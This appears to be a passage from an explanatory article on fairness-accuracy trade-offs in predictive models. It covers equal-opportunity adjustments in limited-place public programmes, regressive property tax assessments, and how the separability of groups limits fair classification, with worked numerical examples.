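A model with a gap of 10 points and an accuracy of 80% lies below the frontier, because its developer could improve both by switching to a model with a gap of 5 points and an accuracy of 82%. The second model is on the frontier, so narrowing its gap to 2 points would lower accuracy to 80%. As the gap approaches zero, each further point of narrowing lowers accuracy by more, as it did for the lender.

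*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) makes a related point about gaps in selection rates. If a classifier is less useful to a firm than the best classifier with no gap, some classifier with no gap is at least as useful. In the example, this applies to any model with accuracy below 78%.

Developers can sometimes find a fairer model by retraining, while losing little accuracy. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compares many models trained on small subsets of the same data. On many datasets, the models' selection-rate gaps varied much more than their accuracy.

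Other models have less room to improve. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) finds that existing fairness methods already come very close to the frontier, the best accuracy possible at each level of fairness, on standard datasets. Better data can still move the frontier. Missing values can lower it, but new features can't, because a model can ignore them.

### Four programmes with limited places

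In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much accuracy an agency loses by requiring parity when it can help only a few people. Three of their four cases came from work with governments. The fourth is a hypothetical programme based on public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations.

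| Programme | Outcome the model predicts | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious safety violation | 500 | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School support, San Salvador | Student doesn't return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students too old for their grade, and others |
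| Help with classroom funding requests | Request misses its funding goal | 1,000 | 24% | Poorer and less poor schools |

Each model ranks cases by risk, and the programme helps the k cases with the highest scores. Rodolfa and colleagues measured precision, the share of selected cases that were true positives. With k fixed, precision, recall (another name for the true positive rate) and accuracy rise and fall together, but precision is more sensitive. In San Salvador, which has about 300,000 students, a one-point fall in precision means reaching 100 fewer students who will drop out, but it lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

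They equalised recall across groups, which is equal opportunity, in four steps:

1. Rank the members of each group by score, using past data.
2. Next to each person, write the share of the group's true positives found so far.
3. Merge the lists in order of that share and take the first k people. This sets the number of places for each group.
4. Fill those places from a later set of people, again by score.

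Suppose a programme has 500 places. Without adjustment, it gives 400 to group A and reaches 240 of the 1,200 people there who need help. It gives the other 100 to group B and reaches 60 of the 600 who need help. Recall is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. If the programme moves 68 places from A to B, it reaches 41 fewer people in need in A and 39 more in B, so recall is about 16.5% in both groups. Overall precision falls only from 60% to 59.6%.

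The real results were similar. Before adjustment, recall in the Kansas programme was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity between age groups in San Salvador was as large as 250%. Adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. The changes in precision were not statistically significant, but with only five to ten time periods per programme, the tests could have missed a small change. The size of the changes is therefore better evidence than the tests.

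The adjustment changed only how many places each group received, so it mostly brought the groups closer to parity with little loss of accuracy, rather than improving both. Choosing a different model would not have been enough in Kansas, where every unadjusted model in the first experiment had a large racial disparity. Using the best model for each group didn't help either. That approach was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, probably because there were so few cases that it was hard to tell which model was best.

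### Why a fixed budget can keep the cost low

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that parity reduced accuracy little because the programmes chose from the top of the ranking, where people who need help are common on both sides of the cutoff. In the example, about 60% of the people who lost places needed help, as did 57% of those who gained them. Further down the ranking, where perhaps one person in five needs help, the programme would have to reassign about 200 places to reach another 40 people in need.

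The lender had no fixed number of loans and approved everyone who was profitable on average. Equal opportunity made it depart from that rule. *Resource-constrained Fairness* finds that the loss from parity is usually largest when the selection rate is close to what an unconstrained classifier would choose, as the lender's was. A small budget also limits the loss of accuracy, because few decisions can change, but it doesn't limit the loss of precision in the same way. When there are places for almost everyone, parity reduces both accuracy and precision only slightly, because few people are left out.

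The same paper proves that if a programme with a fixed budget uses all its places to make the lowest group's recall as high as possible, recall ends up equal across groups. Equalising recall would therefore involve levelling down only if the programme left places empty.

But Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that even with a fixed budget, the loss from requiring equal opportunity can be unlimited when one group is much harder to predict. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom need help, and a programme has 22 places. The model identifies need perfectly in group A but can't distinguish between people in group B. Giving every place to group A reaches 22 people in need. Equal recall requires giving 2 places to A and 20 to B, which reaches about 2 people in need in each group, so precision falls from 100% to about 18%.

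Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker rule. For each group, it counts only the people in need whom the programme could reach if it spent its whole budget on that group, which is 22 in group A and about 2 in group B. To reach the same share of these people in both groups, the programme gives each group 11 places and helps about 12 people in need in total.

### Property tax without a fairness constraint

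American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. If assessors overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, the tax is regressive, because owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their homes' value. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. By one common measure, 98% of these counties had regressive assessments.

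Much of this regressivity comes from missing information. Suppose two houses look identical in a county's records, but one sells for $200,000 and the other, with a better interior, sells for $400,000. A model that values both at $300,000 is 50% too high for the first and 25% too low for the second. Adding a feature that distinguishes them reduces both errors and makes the tax less regressive.

Smith and colleagues used three measures of regressivity, including these two:

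- The price-related differential is the average ratio of assessed value to sale price, divided by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. It is 1.125 for the two houses, and anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.
- The log coefficient is the slope of the logarithm of the assessment ratio against the logarithm of the sale price. It is 0 if assessments are proportional to prices, negative if they are regressive, and −1 if every home gets the same valuation.

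Both measures compare valuation errors between cheap and expensive homes, whereas equalised odds compares error rates between social groups. Smith and colleagues gave simulated valuation models more information, without imposing a fairness constraint, and measured how accuracy and regressivity changed on the most recent year of sales.

In the first test, a simple linear model used three property features, such as floor area and year of construction, and a richer one had up to 12 more. The second test added neighbourhood data from the Census Bureau to models that already used the county's current assessments. This test left out the 17 states that cap increases in assessed value.

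| Information added | Counties tested | Both measures changed significantly | Both improved | One improved, one worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property features | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

In the first test, both measures therefore improved in more than 99% of the counties with significant changes, but fewer than half of the counties tested had such changes. The second test is more relevant to policy because it starts from assessments that counties already use. In that test, census data clearly improved both measures in about one county in seven.

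### When accuracy and regressivity part

Better accuracy doesn't always make a tax fairer. Smith and colleagues derive a formula for two models, A and B, with all quantities calculated from the logarithms of prices:

fairness of B − fairness of A = ½ × [(Var_B − Var_A) + (Bias_A² − Bias_B²) − (MSE_B − MSE_A)]

Var is the variance of a model's predictions, Bias is the average prediction minus the average price, and MSE is the mean squared error. Dividing the result by the variance of the prices gives the change in the log coefficient. In this invented example, the variance of the prices is 0.35 and Bias is zero for every model.

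| Model | Mean squared error | Variance of predictions | Log coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.40 |

B and C are equally accurate, and both are more accurate than A. But C is more regressive than A because C's predictions are closer to the average. If two models have equal bias, the more accurate one is more regressive only when the variance of its predictions is lower by more than its mean squared error is.

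The formula also makes the result in the 907 counties less surprising. For the best possible prediction from a given set of features, the log coefficient equals R² − 1, where R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the model explains. Adding a useful feature to such a model raises R², so it must make the model less regressive. Real models are not perfectly fitted, and the main tests used other measures, so the result was likely but not guaranteed.

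Property tax appeals can make assessments more accurate overall but also more regressive. A successful appeal can correct a valuation that was too high, but owners of expensive homes have more tax at stake and appeal more often. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth by sale price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth.

Changing the type of model can also raise accuracy while making assessments more regressive. *Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear model with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, on Cook County sales. LightGBM explained 89% of the variation in sale prices and the linear model 80%. But LightGBM's assessment ratio fell by about 9% each time a home's value doubled (a price-related bias of −0.091), compared with about 2% for the linear model (−0.016). The models processed some features differently,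 so the type of model may not explain the whole difference.

### Groups that are harder to classify

Missing information can cause gaps in classification too. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) explain the conflict between the two by how well the available features separate positives from negatives in each group. They measure this separation by Chernoff information, C, which approximates the exponent in the best classifier's error rate. When positives and negatives are equally common, that error rate is at most e^(−C), so a higher C lowers the limit. For two normal distributions with the same spread, C is d²/8, where d is the distance between their means in standard deviations.

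In their example, both groups take an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is positive. Positives average 4 in both groups, but negatives average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other, so separability is 2 for the privileged group and 9/8 for the other. The error rates below follow from these distributions.

| Classifier for the less separable group | Positives missed | Negatives accepted | Overall error |
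|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate cutoff | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Equal opportunity, with a second test | 2.3% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

The privileged group's best classifier misses 2.3% of positives. Matching that rate for the other group requires a lower cutoff, which classifies more negatives as positive. Adding a second test, on which this group's positives score one standard deviation higher on average than its negatives, removes most of the extra error. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature increases a group's separability exactly when it contains information about the label that the existing features lack. *Algorithm Design* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about when an extra input lowers a group's minimum error.

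More information can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose both groups take the second test, but it separates the privileged group's positives and negatives by three standard deviations. The best classifiers then miss 5.7% of positives in the less separable group and 0.6% in the privileged one. Both groups gain, but the gap grows from 4.4 to 5.1 points. This may be why better chest X-ray models didn't reliably narrow gaps.

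Dutta and colleagues prove, as Zeng and colleagues did for the credit thresholds, that such a fair classifier is the most accurate one on some other, "ideal" population. In the example's ideal population, the less separable group's negatives average 0, as the privileged group's do. Such a population always exists mathematically, so a developer can't use the proof to determine whether the real data are distorted.

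### What better data cost

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) recommends collecting more cases or measuring better variables when data limit accuracy. More cases mainly help when a group's small sample makes its predictions unstable. They don't help a model distinguish between two houses that look identical in the records.

New variables can be hard to collect. Assessors usually can't see inside homes, and many offices lack money or technical staff. Census data are free, but they describe neighbourhoods rather than individual houses. In hiring or lending, asking only disadvantaged applicants for more evidence would burden the people the change is supposed to help. Dutta and colleagues reply that applicants often welcome the chance to provide more information, as when an interview follows a CV check, and that an institution can ask everyone for the same information.

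### Sale prices as the true value

A sale price is also an imperfect measure of a home's value. Suppose a county correctly values two identical houses at $300,000, but one seller bargains badly and gets $280,000 while the other gets $320,000. The assessment ratios are 1.07 for the cheaper sale and 0.94 for the other, so correct valuations look regressive. Smith and colleagues argue that this distortion cancels out when they compare two models, provided it doesn't depend on how the models value homes.

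Racial bias in the housing market is harder to correct. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below similar homes elsewhere. A model that predicts sale prices perfectly would reproduce any such discount. It could still make taxes fairer, because many of these homes are now assessed too high even for their sale prices. In the Census test, average assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, but these averages don't show what happened to individual Black homeowners.

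### What remains once the data are fixed

Even the best prediction from the available features is regressive by the log coefficient unless it is perfect. To reduce regressivity further without new data, an assessor has to change what the model aims for. Acevedo Villena and colleagues did this with LightGBM, keeping the same sales and features. One of their two methods gives more weight to errors on unusually cheap and unusually expensive homes. These are its results on sales from late 2023 and 2024, which the model had not seen:

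| Strength of the penalty | Price-related bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.088 | $75,976 |
| About 1 | −0.045 | $75,468 |
| About 10 | 0.013 | $78,110 |
| 100 | 0.042 | $82,094 |

The moderate penalty roughly halved the price-related bias and slightly reduced the average error in dollars. But it raised the error in log prices, which the original model was trained to minimise, by 3.1%. The researchers attribute small improvements in dollar accuracy partly to a shift in the overall level of valuations. On 2025 sales, the same penalty reduced the bias by 39% and raised the log error by 1.7%. Stronger penalties clearly reduced accuracy and eventually made the tax slightly progressive by this measure.

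The moderate penalty also left the median valuation 53% above the sale price among the cheapest thirtieth of homes sold in late 2023 and 2024. Sorting homes by sale price exaggerates such errors, however.
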